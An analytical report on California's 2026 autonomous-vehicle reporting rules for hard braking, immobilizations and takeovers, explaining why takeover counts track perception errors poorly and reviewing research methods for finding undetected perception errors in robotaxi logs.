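Companies must now report more than crashes and takeovers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents hard braking and immobilizations as new safety metrics alongside system failures. Which reports a company must file depends on its permit.

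| Report | Tests with a safety driver | Driverless tests | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure with a takeover | Monthly | No | Quarterly, but only where someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Immobilization | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles in automated mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Holders of any of the three permits must pass on federal crash reports. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the new duties overlap with federal ones and do not change the separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis.

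A company must report a braking event if the driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, the car loses at least 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), and the speed limit is 35 mph or higher. If a car brakes evenly to stop for a stationary ghost object, the braking is hard enough to report only if the ghost appears within about 24 metres at 35 mph, or about 84 metres at 65 mph. On a street with a 25 or 30 mph limit, the company doesn't have to report the braking, however hard it is.

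Whenever a test car brakes hard enough, even if nothing goes wrong afterwards, the company must report what type of object the system perceived, how far away it was and how quickly the car was closing on it. This is an advance on US crash reports, which have no field for perceived objects.

The report still has no field for what was really there or for the cause, so what the system recognised can't be compared with what was on the road. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* lists "no recognized object" among its suggested answers, but this doesn't count ghosts, because a ghost is an object that the system does recognise. If the car brakes for a vehicle that doesn't exist, the company's correct answer is "another vehicle", the same as for a real one. "No recognized object" fits better when the system brakes without being able to classify anything, or when an end-to-end system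 produces no list of objects.

The coordinates may be more useful. Their four decimal places locate an event to within about 11 metres from north to south. If ten cars from one company brake hard for an "object on the road" at the same spot under the same bridge over several weeks, either objects keep ending up there or the cars are reacting to the bridge's shadow. A single event on an ordinary street would leave it unclear whether the object was real.

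A rate is harder to calculate because the braking reports cover only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher, while companies report each vehicle's total miles in automated mode without separating them by speed limit. Suppose two companies each report 100,000 miles and 20 braking events. If one drove 80,000 of its miles on the faster roads and the other drove 20,000, the first had one event every 4,000 eligible miles and the second had one every 1,000.

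The rule may also leave out a new test fleet's first two months of testing. Under its literal wording, a company's first braking report covers the period starting 60 days after the state issues the permit. The DMV's memo instead treats the 60 days as the deadline for a driverless fleet's first report, which seems the more sensible reading.

The largest gap, shown in the last column of the table, is that companies don't file braking reports for cars in commercial service, so the data will come only from test cars. A company applying for a commercial permit must give the DMV every reportable braking event from the previous 12 months, along with immobilizations for Levels 4 and 5 or system failures for Level 3. After the state grants the permit, the company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that brakes for a shadow, even if this happens every day, unless there is a crash that it must report.

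Workplace injury records give some idea of what goes unreported. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that TechCrunch examined data employers had sent to the US workplace-safety regulator and found that hard braking had injured safety drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars. Transdev, which employs safety drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, largely caused by aggressive braking. In at least two cases the car braked for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described sudden braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles its fleet had driven.

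These people were in the driver's seat when the car braked, and most of what they reported was about the braking itself. The event went on record because of a sprained neck, and the same braking might have left no public record if a better headrest had prevented the injury.

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A stop of any length counts. The company reports how long the car was stopped, what it tried before a person intervened, how the car left the lane, and whether it had blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. As with braking, the report has no field for the cause.

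It is unclear whether a stop counts when a remote assistant gets the car moving again. The definition requires a person to retrieve or drive the car, and an assistant who only gives advice does neither. But the list of ways the car might have left the lane includes "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", so some companies might count such stops and others might not.

### Four perception errors and the reports they produce

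The effect of all these conditions is easiest to see with particular errors.

| What happens | Old disengagement report | New reports | Does the report reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for a ghost and nobody takes over | No | Braking report, if a test car brakes hard enough on a fast enough road | No, because the ghost looks like a real object |
| The car misses a cyclist and the safety driver takes over early | Probably | Only if the company considers the miss a system failure | Possibly, in the description of causes |
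| The car misses a pedestrian who never enters its path | No | No | There is no report |
| A driverless car stops for a ghost and staff have to retrieve it | Unlikely, as there is no safety driver | Immobilization report | No, because the report gives no cause |

In the first case, a test car is travelling at 40 mph when it detects a nonexistent vehicle 30 metres ahead. It brakes at 5.3 m/s², the false detection disappears after a second, and the safety driver lets the software keep driving. The company must file a braking report, with "another vehicle" as the object and 30 metres as the range. If the false detection had been 40 metres ahead, the car would have needed to brake at only 4 m/s², and no report would have been required. A car in commercial service would not have required a report at either distance. The old rule would have missed all of these events, so the new rules are better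 at catching them, but only for test cars.

The missed cyclist is the opposite case, because a company might have had to report it under the old definition but not under the new one. She is approaching from the right, the software doesn't detect her, and the safety driver brakes two seconds before their paths would cross. Under the old definition, the company would have had to report this if it agreed that safety required the takeover. Under the new one, it might argue that the takeover was precautionary. That argument looks weak, because the driver was responding to an actual software error, and the DMV wants the data to reflect "actual performance issues". A stronger argument would be that the missed detection wasn't a "malfunction". The braking rule wouldn't require a report, because it covers braking by the driving system and here the safety driver braked.

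Neither the old rules nor the new ones record the miss with no consequence, because the pedestrian stays on the kerb, no one takes over, and the car neither brakes nor stops. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. Such a notice might reveal a missed stop sign. But driving past a person on the kerb is legal, and nobody on the pavement could tell that the software had missed her.

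The stalled car produces the most detailed report of the four. It stops for a barrier that isn't there, a remote assistant fails to get it going, and an employee arrives 25 minutes later and drives it away. The DMV will learn where the car stopped, how long it was stuck and who moved it, but not that it stopped for a nonexistent barrier. Waymo's cars have also stopped during a power cut in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If a power cut strands fifty cars in one evening, the quarterly total of immobilizations will rise by fifty, and a reader who treats that total as a sign of perception errors would conclude that the software had become much worse.

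### Whether misreading the road is a malfunction

Whether a missed cyclist counts depends on whether "malfunction" includes cases where the software runs exactly as its engineers built it but still gets the scene wrong, as Uber's did in Tempe.

A company that wanted a narrow definition of "malfunction" could find support in engineering practice and in California's rules. Safety engineers distinguish functional safety, which deals with hazards from faults, from the safety of the intended function, which deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. California requires every permit applicant to provide evidence on both, as separate items. The company could argue that the DMV therefore knows the difference, and would have written "malfunction or insufficient performance" if it had meant to include the second kind.

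The definition gives more support to a broad reading. It includes situations where the system's performance of the driving task is "degraded or inhibited", and the rules define the driving task to include detecting, recognising and classifying objects. A system that fails to detect a cyclist is performing that part of the task badly. The Final Statement of Reasons also describes a failure as "a malfunction or degradation", which is wider than a malfunction alone.

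The categories of cause also suggest that failures include more than broken parts and crashed programs. Otherwise, companies would rarely need to list construction or the actions of other road users as causes. For example, an unfamiliar arrangement of traffic cones can easily cause software to misinterpret a scene even when the lidar is working. Weather is weaker evidence because heavy rain or snow can disable a working sensor.

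Even on the broad reading, the failure has to prevent the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", and the rule sets no duration or frequency for this. A company might argue that missing one cyclist in 10,000 miles does not make its system unreliable. That argument would fail if the car missed cyclists every evening when the sun was low. Most real cases will fall between these two, and the company is the first to decide whether the rule covers each one.

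The broad reading fits the text better, but a company could adopt the narrow one in good faith and would then report far fewer perception errors each month than a competitor using the broad one. The DMV could prevent much of this discrepancy by publishing a few worked examples.

The question may soon be tested in practice. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after what it called recurring incursions into active construction zones. In one incident, three robotaxis entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. CBS News reports that the restrictions will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, and that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones.

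Driverless cars have no safety driver, so these incursions fall outside section 227.56 however one defines a malfunction. But Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over on a test permit because the car fails to recognise a closed lane, Waymo will have to decide whether the software malfunctioned. On the narrow reading of "malfunction", it could leave the takeover out of its monthly report, even though the DMV banned its driverless cars from the freeway for the same kind of behaviour.

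## Comparing perception-error rates with takeover rates

A company keeps its own record of takeovers, regardless of what it reports to California, and can compare that record with the perception errors in its logs to find what share of the errors led a human to act. That share can vary enough between cars and drivers for the two rates to move in opposite directions, so takeovers alone are not a reliable way to track perception errors.

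### Joining the two records

One record lists perception errors with their types and start and end times. Reviewers find the errors by checking the car's object list against the reference truth. The other record lists takeovers. In their 236-kilometre road test of a car running Autoware, described in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) identified takeovers by finding the moments when the vehicle's control interface left automated mode.

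Engineers have to align the timestamps in the error and takeover records before they can match them. The sensors, the driving computer and a safety driver's tablet may each use a separate clock. An offset of one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres, can make a takeover appear to come before the error that provoked it. Engineers can measure the offset by comparing the timestamps of an event that appears in both records, such as a hard press of the brake pedal.

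Analysts pair each takeover with any error that was under way at that moment or began shortly before. People need a second or two to react, so a very short time window misses genuine pairs, while a long one creates false pairs. If the log contains 60 errors an hour, most of them trivial, and the window is 10 seconds, about 15% of takeovers would match an error by coincidence. If the log contains only errors in or near the car's path, at 1.5 an hour, the figure falls to 0.4%.

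Even when a perception error and a takeover happen close together, the timing doesn't prove that the error caused the takeover. In the Autoware test, an expert reviewed the scene before each takeover and traced the chain of causes, but only from recorded data, which didn't include what the driver was thinking. The researchers suggest interviewing drivers afterwards or having them record a short note at the time.

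The perception-error and takeover counts must come from the same software version and the same driving. Perception software often keeps running while a human drives, but errors during those minutes can't lead to a takeover, so they don't belong in the comparison. The mix of roads must match too, because takeovers can be concentrated in certain settings. Seegert and colleagues' car had 127 takeovers per 1,000 kilometres, mostly at lower speeds near stationary objects and traffic lights.

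### Errors and takeovers in one table

Once engineers have divided the driving into short stretches of, say, 10 seconds, each stretch belongs in one of four cells.

| | A human took over | Nobody took over |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception error** | The human probably reacted to the error, but may have had another reason | Nobody noticed the error, or someone noticed it and let the car continue |
| **No perception error** | Something else went wrong, or the human was overcautious | Ordinary driving |

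For the Autoware car, the left column contains 12 takeovers with a perception error and 18 without. Planning caused 8 of those 18, overcautious humans 6, hardware 3, and the software that works out the car's position 1. In 8 of the 12 perception cases, the software lost an object it had been tracking. In one of these, it lost a bus directly ahead, and the planner accelerated into the space where the bus still was. The other 4 perception cases involved traffic lights.

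The split between perception and planning errors depends on what counts as a perception error. Two of the planning cases involved a vehicle that other traffic had hidden until it was too late for the car to react. The researchers blamed the planner for not anticipating it, since the perception software had correctly reported everything the sensors could detect. A tester who counts hidden vehicles as missed objects would classify both cases as perception errors, making the split 14 and 16.

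Takeover reports cover only events that led to a takeover. They can show what share of takeovers involved a perception error, but not what share of perception errors led to a takeover, because that calculation also needs the errors that didn't lead to one.

Seegert and colleagues' success rate for traffic lights can miss perception errors. They report a rate of 98.7% because their car passed 312 of 316 lights without a takeover. But if the software read a red light as green while the car was waiting behind another vehicle, nobody would have needed to take over, and the light would have counted as a success. The car misread at least 4 of the 316 lights.

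### How errors can rise while takeovers fall

For a given amount of driving, the link between the two rates is

takeovers caused by perception errors = perception errors × chance that the human notices × chance that the human acts after noticing

The invented example below compares two releases of the same company's software on the same roads. All counts are per 1,000 kilometres.

| | Release A | Release B | Change |
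|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant perception errors | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Chance that the driver notices | 25% | 10% | |
| Chance that the driver acts after noticing | 40% | 40% | |
| Share of errors acted on | 10% | 4% | |
| Takeovers caused by errors | 2 | 1.2 | −40% |
| Errors without a takeover | 18 | 28.8 | +60% |

Release B makes 50% more errors, but a manager who looked only at takeovers would conclude that it perceives the road better. The 1.2 takeovers could come from 12 errors of which drivers acted on 10%, or from 120 errors of which drivers acted on 1%.

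Drivers might act on a smaller share of Release B's errors because the errors are briefer and the software corrects them before anyone can react. The drivers might also have spent months in a car that rarely did anything odd, or the company might have told them to step in later. If the company then told them to be more careful and the share went back up to 10%, Release B would have 3 takeovers per 1,000 kilometres with the same software.

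Real totals also include takeovers for other reasons. If planning faults or nervousness led Release A's drivers to take over 3 more times and Release B's drivers to take over once more, the totals would be 5 and 2.2, and the apparent improvement would grow to 56%.

Small samples also make the two releases hard to compare. Over 10,000 kilometres, they would have about 20 and 12 takeovers caused by errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over 100,000 kilometres, they would have about 200 and 120, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

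### What supervisors notice and when they act

A safety driver watches the road and the car's behaviour. Unless a screen shows her the objects the car has detected, she usually learns of a perception error only when the car does something unexpected.

Drivers sometimes fail to avoid a hazard even when they see it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers on a track in cars with highly reliable automation that the drivers had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel didn't prevent these crashes, and neither did explicit instructions about the system's limits. The researchers concluded that drivers have to understand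 that they need to act, not just look in the right direction.

People also become worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching still images is very different from supervising a car, but if a similar effect occurred on the road, drivers would catch a smaller share of perception errors as the errors became rarer. Takeovers would then fall faster than errors, making progress look greater than it was.

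Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found in an older experiment with simulated flight tasks that people caught far fewer failures of an automated monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This happened when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but not when monitoring was their only task. This suggests that a safety driver who only supervises may catch more errors than a car owner who is also talking to passengers or choosing music. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure how a professional safety driver's attention changes over months in the same car.

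In the Autoware test, by contrast, 6 of the 30 takeovers happened while the car was driving safely and legally, according to the log analysis. In five of them the car was approaching an object it had detected, and in the sixth it was approaching the stop line at a traffic light. Seegert and colleagues attribute these takeovers to a lack of trust and recommend showing the driver how confident the system is.

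The mistrust was understandable because this car needed a takeover about every 13 minutes on average. By contrast, the drivers on Victor and colleagues' track had half an hour of smooth driving before anything went wrong. Drivers may therefore take over needlessly in a prototype that often fails, and too rarely in a car that usually drives well.

A better display could also raise or lower the total number of takeovers, even if the software made the same errors as before. Seeing that the car had detected a parked van would reassure the driver, but she might also notice that a cyclist was missing from the display before the car did anything odd.

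### Replaying what the human prevented

To find out whether a takeover was necessary, engineers can load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the human's action and let the software continue. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), a commentary by the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton, describes Waymo using this method. He lists what a replay can reveal:

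- the safety driver was worried about nothing
- another driver caused a tricky situation
- the car would have done something undesirable but harmless
- the car would have done something dangerous without consequences, such as leaving its lane when nobody was nearby
- the car would have touched or hit something, with anything from no damage to a death

Counting only necessary interventions is much more informative than a raw count of disengagements. When Templeton was writing, Waymo's reported distance per disengagement had just risen from 5,600 to 11,000 miles. He writes that the distance per necessary intervention was much longer, but that Waymo had not published it for a long time.

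Replaying a takeover in simulation can give a badly wrong result when the takeover followed a perception error. Suppose the software misses a cyclist and the safety driver brakes. If engineers build the simulated street from the car's own object list, it contains no cyclist. The simulated car drives through the place where she was, the simulator records no collision, and the engineers may wrongly file the takeover as needless.

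The simulated street therefore has to come from the reference truth, while the planner receives the faulty object list it had on the road. Even then, engineers have to decide how long the error would have lasted. Running the perception software on the recorded sensor data helps only briefly, because the real car braked and the simulated one didn't. After 2 seconds of braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h, the real car is 8 metres behind the simulated one, so its cameras recorded the scene from the wrong place. Engineers can generate artificial images for the missing viewpoint, but the software may respond differently to those than to real ones.

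Other people's behaviour is also uncertain. The cyclist may have kept going because she saw the car slow down, and might have stopped if it hadn't. A single replay doesn't show how the result depends on these assumptions. If the simulated car stops in time when the software detects the cyclist within a second but hits her when detection takes longer, the engineers should report both outcomes.

Seegert and colleagues had their expert judge from the logs, rather than from simulation, whether the car would have recovered. They acknowledge that this is subjective and recommend adding objective measures, such as the time left before a collision.

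### When the driver's seat is empty

For driverless fleets, the usual substitutes for takeover counts are counts of remote assistance requests, stalled cars and hard braking. Each depends on a different part of the system, and none depends only on perception.

Cruise published the clearest figures on remote assistance, in November 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that humans were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban environments, and a spokesperson added that a session began about every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo. That is roughly 125 to 155 sessions per 1,000 kilometres. If we assume the cars averaged 15 mph, a typical session lasted about 20 to 45 seconds.

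Humans helped in only some of those sessions. In Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), Vogt explains that the car often opened a session before it was clear that it would need help, and resolved many before a human had looked. Others were quick requests to confirm that the car could proceed.

The replies to Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry contain no comparable rate. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that without standard definitions, such numbers are impossible to compare and potentially misleading. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolve the vast majority before a human answers. It also called the raw number of requests "not material to understanding the performance" of its driving system, although it tracks that number by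 city and time of day to plan staffing.

Outsiders can't work out the rate of assistance requests from Waymo's staffing either. About 70 assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drives about 4 million miles in that time. If the assistants were busy half the time and each answer took 30 seconds, they would answer a request about every 6 miles. If they were busy a tenth of the time and each answer took two minutes, they would answer one about every 113 miles.

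Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, falling to about 6% by 2026. It attributes the fall to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres, which are mainly planning improvements. The fall in share also doesn't show how the rate of these interactions changed, and Motional didn't state the total number of interactions in either year.

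The formula needs a different second factor for remote requests, because the software has to detect its own difficulty. A new release that makes more errors but is also more confident could send fewer requests. A fall in requests therefore indicates improvement only if someone has checked that the software hasn't become overconfident.

Stalled cars are easier for outsiders to see. The California Public Utilities Commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) disclosed 1,593 of them during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, among 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That is almost two per car, but it isn't a normal rate because the day was exceptional.

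Those stops are also a poor measure of perception errors. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they recognised the dark lights in the vast majority of cases. Some cars still asked a human for confirmation, and from about 5 p.m. the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them. As a result, some cars waited at junctions they had perceived correctly. The total may also include ordinary traffic delays, and Waymo says only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help.

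People in the city reported far fewer incidents than the cars logged. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Waymo logged about 38 stops for every incident the city identified, although the two counts cover slightly different hours and areas. The agency believes its own count is too low, because staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time for paperwork. It can't check the difference because Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed data.

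The count also depends heavily on which regulator's definition applies. More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. If the DMV's new immobilization rule had been in force and counted only cars that a person had to retrieve, at most 64 stops would have qualified.

Hard braking may be a better proxy for detections of ghost objects, because a car can brake for a ghost object without requesting help. But California's new braking reports cover only test cars, so they won't give a rate for robotaxis in commercial service.

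### Comparing two companies

The Autoware research car needed a takeover every 4.9 miles, and Cruise's robotaxis opened a remote session every four to five miles. These similar rates don't show which car perceived the road better, because they count different events. A takeover meant that a human took control of the Autoware car, whereas a remote session meant that Cruise's software sent a query, which it often resolved before anyone looked.

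Companies may also count remote sessions differently. Cruise counted a session when the car initiated it, but Aurora starts recording one when a specialist opens the assistance software. A request that the truck resolves before then might not appear in Aurora's count.

Takeover rates have similar problems even when companies report under one rule. Seegert and colleagues cite an analysis of California's old reports that found rates from one disengagement every 5,000 miles to three per mile. Some of that 15,000-fold range surely comes from differences in how well the cars drive, but roads, instructions and reporting also differ and contribute to it.

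Two companies' perception-error rates can be compared soundly if both count errors by the same rules and score their cars against equally accurate reference data. They should also report separate rates for each type of road, with enough events that chance can't explain the difference. Comparing takeovers as a sign of perception errors also requires knowing what share of errors each company's drivers respond to by taking over. Companies would have to measure that share themselves, and it could change whenever they hired new drivers or rewrote their instructions to drivers.

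An independent tester could avoid much of this problem by driving both cars over the same route, in similar traffic and weather, with the same safety drivers. Comparing two releases from one company is even easier, especially if the drivers don't know which release they are supervising. Seegert and colleagues' fixed 9.9-kilometre loop would suit such a test, though a company could end up tuning its software to that loop.

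May Mobility is right that today's remote-assistance figures aren't comparable. That is a good reason for a regulator to define a session, as the Public Utilities Commission did for stoppages, but it does little to justify keeping the figures secret. The definition would have to specify whether a session starts when the car sends a request or when a human looks at it, and whether to count requests that the car resolves by itself.

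## Finding errors that no human saw

To compare perception errors with takeovers, a company needs to find the errors that nobody reacted to. Several methods can do this, and they catch different errors. The company can correct the recording afterwards with a larger model, compare sensors or models with each other, or check the object list against rules about how objects behave. It can also run a new model silently beside the active one, or have people review randomly chosen driving.

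Suppose a car with cameras and lidar is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street. A parked van hides most of a pedestrian standing at the kerb, and the software leaves her off its object list for 1.5 seconds, until the car has a clear view of her. A minute later, low sun glares off a wet patch in the next lane, and the software reports a stationary car there for 2 seconds with 90% confidence. The pedestrian stays where she is and the car's own lane is clear, so the car doesn't brake and the safety driver notices neither error.

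### Correcting the recording with later frames

Driving software has to identify what is on the road using only the frames recorded so far. A program that processes the recording afterwards can also use later frames, and it can run for longer. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach at Waymo. The software runs a detector on five lidar frames at a time and links the detections of each object into a track. It then gathers the lidar points that fell on that object during the recording and uses them to correct the object's box in each frame. If only the rear of a minivan was visible at first, the software can use a later view of its side to work out its full length for the earlier frames.

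Three experienced labellers relabelled five 20-second recordings from Waymo's public dataset, and the researchers scored their labels and the software's against the published ones. The average precision for vehicles was 86.5% for the humans and 85.4% for the software. Two years later, *DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reached 90.2% on the same recordings. According to Ma and colleagues, the humans had relabelled from single frames, while the published labels drew on several, so these scores don't quite show that software labels better than people.

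A company would find a car's errors by comparing the corrected list with the one the car had while driving. These researchers mainly wanted cheap training labels, so they don't report how many errors such a comparison finds. They report how many objects the corrected list still misses, but that number depends heavily on how they count.

In *Once Detected, Never Lost*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023) extend each track forwards and backwards in time, because an object can't have come from nowhere. This cut the share of vehicle boxes that their system missed completely from 2.05% to 0.48%, and of pedestrian boxes from 2.21% to 0.53%. But they counted an object as missed only if none of up to 200 predicted boxes in the frame overlapped it at all, including boxes with low confidence. Ma and colleagues counted a track as found only if a single predicted track matched at least 80% of its boxes,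 and by that standard their system found 58% of vehicle tracks and 52% of pedestrian tracks.

Backward tracking works well for the pedestrian by the van. Once the car sees her clearly, the software can extend her track back into the 1.5 seconds when she was missing from the car's own list, and the comparison flags a missed object. This works less well if only a few laser pulses reached her. Half of the objects that Fan and colleagues' method missed completely had fewer than 5 lidar points, and 90% had fewer than 24. Short tracks were another weakness. If she had stepped into a doorway after a second, the software might have had no good view to start from.

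The ghost car should be easy to catch because the lidar data show bare road in every frame. But the corrected list can also include vehicles that don't exist. Fan and colleagues' system produced about one high-confidence false detection for every 130 real vehicle boxes, though some of these false detections were probably real vehicles with badly placed boxes.

Their system processes a 20-second recording in 46 seconds, compared with 928 seconds for Qi and colleagues' pipeline. At that speed, an hour of driving takes 2.3 hours of computing, which is practical for a sample but demanding for a whole fleet. These figures are from 2023, and companies may well use better tools privately.

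### Errors in the labels

The corrected list is only as good as the human labels researchers use for training and scoring. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public image sets, including the street-scene sets KITTI and Cityscapes. Over three rounds, annotators marked every object they could see. Others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people then voted on each object's category. Experts checked the results on 600 randomly chosen KITTI images and all 500 Cityscapes validation images.

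| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects still missing after relabelling | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Large, clear objects found to be missing, relative to the number of original labels | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The 41.5% overstates the problem because it includes objects in regions that KITTI's makers deliberately marked as "don't care". The last row counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose category had at least 80% of the vote. Most of the missing labels were therefore for small or doubtful objects, but an object that looks small can still be close enough to matter. In a KITTI image, an adult 30 metres away is about 40 pixels tall. An adult 35 metres ahead would fall below the limit, and a car at 50 km/h would reach her in 2.5 seconds.

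Missing labels can lower a good detector's score, because a distant van that a car correctly detects is counted as a ghost if the labellers left it out. On KITTI, the average precision of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29% to 39% when Penquitt and colleagues switched to the new labels, probably because some of its supposed ghosts were real objects. YOLOv8-L, which had been trained on the original labels, fell from 75% to 27%, apparently because it had learned to leave out the same objects as the labellers.

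Labels can also be wrong about position. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) checks labels against a reference vehicle of measured size and position. Hand-drawn boxes scored 99.8% when the required overlap with the true box was 0.5, but 67.6% when it was 0.7 and height counted. So people almost always found the vehicle but often drew the box somewhat wrong. An error finder that requires a very close match would report many of these drawing errors as errors by the car.

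### When two sensors or two models disagree

A company can find some errors without human labels by running separate detectors on the lidar and camera data and comparing the results. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) tried this on nuScenes in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, after people at a self-driving company told them that the two detectors sometimes disagreed. Their check projects each lidar box onto the camera image and looks for a camera box in the same place. They inspected 50 random disagreements the check had found, and in 49 of them at least one detector was wrong.

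The 98% precision was probably easy to achieve because the camera detector was a general-purpose model with a mean average precision of only 10.6% on this data before further training. When one detector is that poor, almost any disagreement between the two will come from an error, usually by the poor one. The researchers didn't measure recall, so the result doesn't show how many errors the two detectors shared.

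The sample code in the paper counts lidar boxes that have no matching camera box, so it would flag the pedestrian if the lidar detector found her and the camera detector did not. It would miss the ghost car, which exists only in the camera data, unless someone also counted camera boxes that have no matching lidar box. A car that combines all its sensor data before detecting anything has no separate lists to compare, so engineers would have to add a detector for each sensor.

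Two models can also disagree about the same sensor data. Penquitt and colleagues measured how well such disagreements reveal errors by comparing Grounding DINO's detections with the original human labels. They used their relabelled data to identify which disagreements were real label errors, then calculated precision and recall. The errors included missing objects, misplaced boxes and wrong categories.

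| How a reviewer chooses what to check | KITTI: precision | KITTI: recall | Cityscapes: precision | Cityscapes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every detection without a matching label | 1.8% | 99.99% | 1.5% | 99.6% |
| Only those in which the detector is most confident | 57% | 62% | 28% | 44% |
| ObjectLab, a method built for finding label errors | 41% | 34% | 24% | 39% |

Someone who checked every disagreement on KITTI would find nearly all the known errors, but would have to look at about 56 disagreements for each error found. Checking only the most confident detections saves most of that work but misses more than a third of the errors. This simple ranking by confidence beat ObjectLab and the other specialised methods. The results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the same data. A company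 searching new recordings wouldn't know the best cut-off in advance.

These tests looked for errors in human labels. A search for a car's own errors uses the same comparison with the roles reversed. Its precision and recall could be quite different, because a robotaxi's detector makes different mistakes from a person drawing boxes.

### Rules about what objects can do

Real objects don't repeatedly vanish and reappear, and three cars can't occupy the same space. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues wrote short programs that use such facts to check a detector's output from one moment to the next. They tested three of these programs on night-time video of street traffic and, for each program, again inspected 50 random cases it had flagged.

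| Rule | What it flags | Hits that were real detector errors | Missed pedestrian | Ghost car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object that vanishes and soon returns | 48 of 50 | Only if the software had listed her before the gap | No |
| Appear | An object that is present only briefly | 44 of 50 | No | Only if "briefly" includes 2 seconds |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 50 of 50 | No | No |

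In the remaining hits for the first two rules, the detector was right and the mistake came from the program that follows objects from frame to frame. With only 50 hits per rule, the precision of the appear rule could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. The paper gives no recall for any of the rules. The rules did catch errors that a search for low confidence scores would have missed, with detector confidence as high as the 94th percentile of all its boxes.

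The time limit largely determines what the first two rules catch. If the flicker rule ignores gaps longer than one second, it misses a pedestrian who disappears for 1.5 seconds. A limit of 3 seconds would catch her, but would also flag many people who just walked behind a van. Checking whether anything blocked the car's view would remove many of these false alarms. The rule would still flag the ghost car, because a real parked car cannot vanish from open road in full view of the lidar.

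Writing a rule for every kind of error is tedious. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, instead let their software learn what is normal from existing labels. An engineer names a few features, such as an object's volume and speed, and the software works out how common each value is for trucks, pedestrians and so on. It averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over the object's track. In the paper's example, a truck has two volume readings with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 and one speed reading with a likelihood of 0.21, so its score is

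(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) ÷ 3 ≈ −1.17

To find objects that human labellers missed, the software ranks the tracks that a detector reported but no human labelled, with the most plausible first. To find ghosts, it reverses the ranking.

The best evidence on recall comes from one 15-second recording that the researchers searched exhaustively. Human labellers had missed 24 objects in it, and the software ranked 18 of them (75%) among its top ten suggestions for each category. In a public dataset from Lyft, the researchers found missing labels in 32 of 46 recordings. In that dataset, 69% of the software's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for a handwritten rule.

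The software also found a motorcycle that both the labelling company and an internal audit had missed. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second, because other vehicles hid it. That miss casts some doubt on the 75%. An exhaustive search can miss objects too, so the true number of missing objects may have been higher than 24.

For errors by the detector itself, 82% of the top ten suggestions in five Lyft recordings were real, even after the researchers had removed everything that the simpler rules could find. Only 42% were real when the suggestions were detections with middling confidence scores. Some of the errors had confidence scores as high as 95%.

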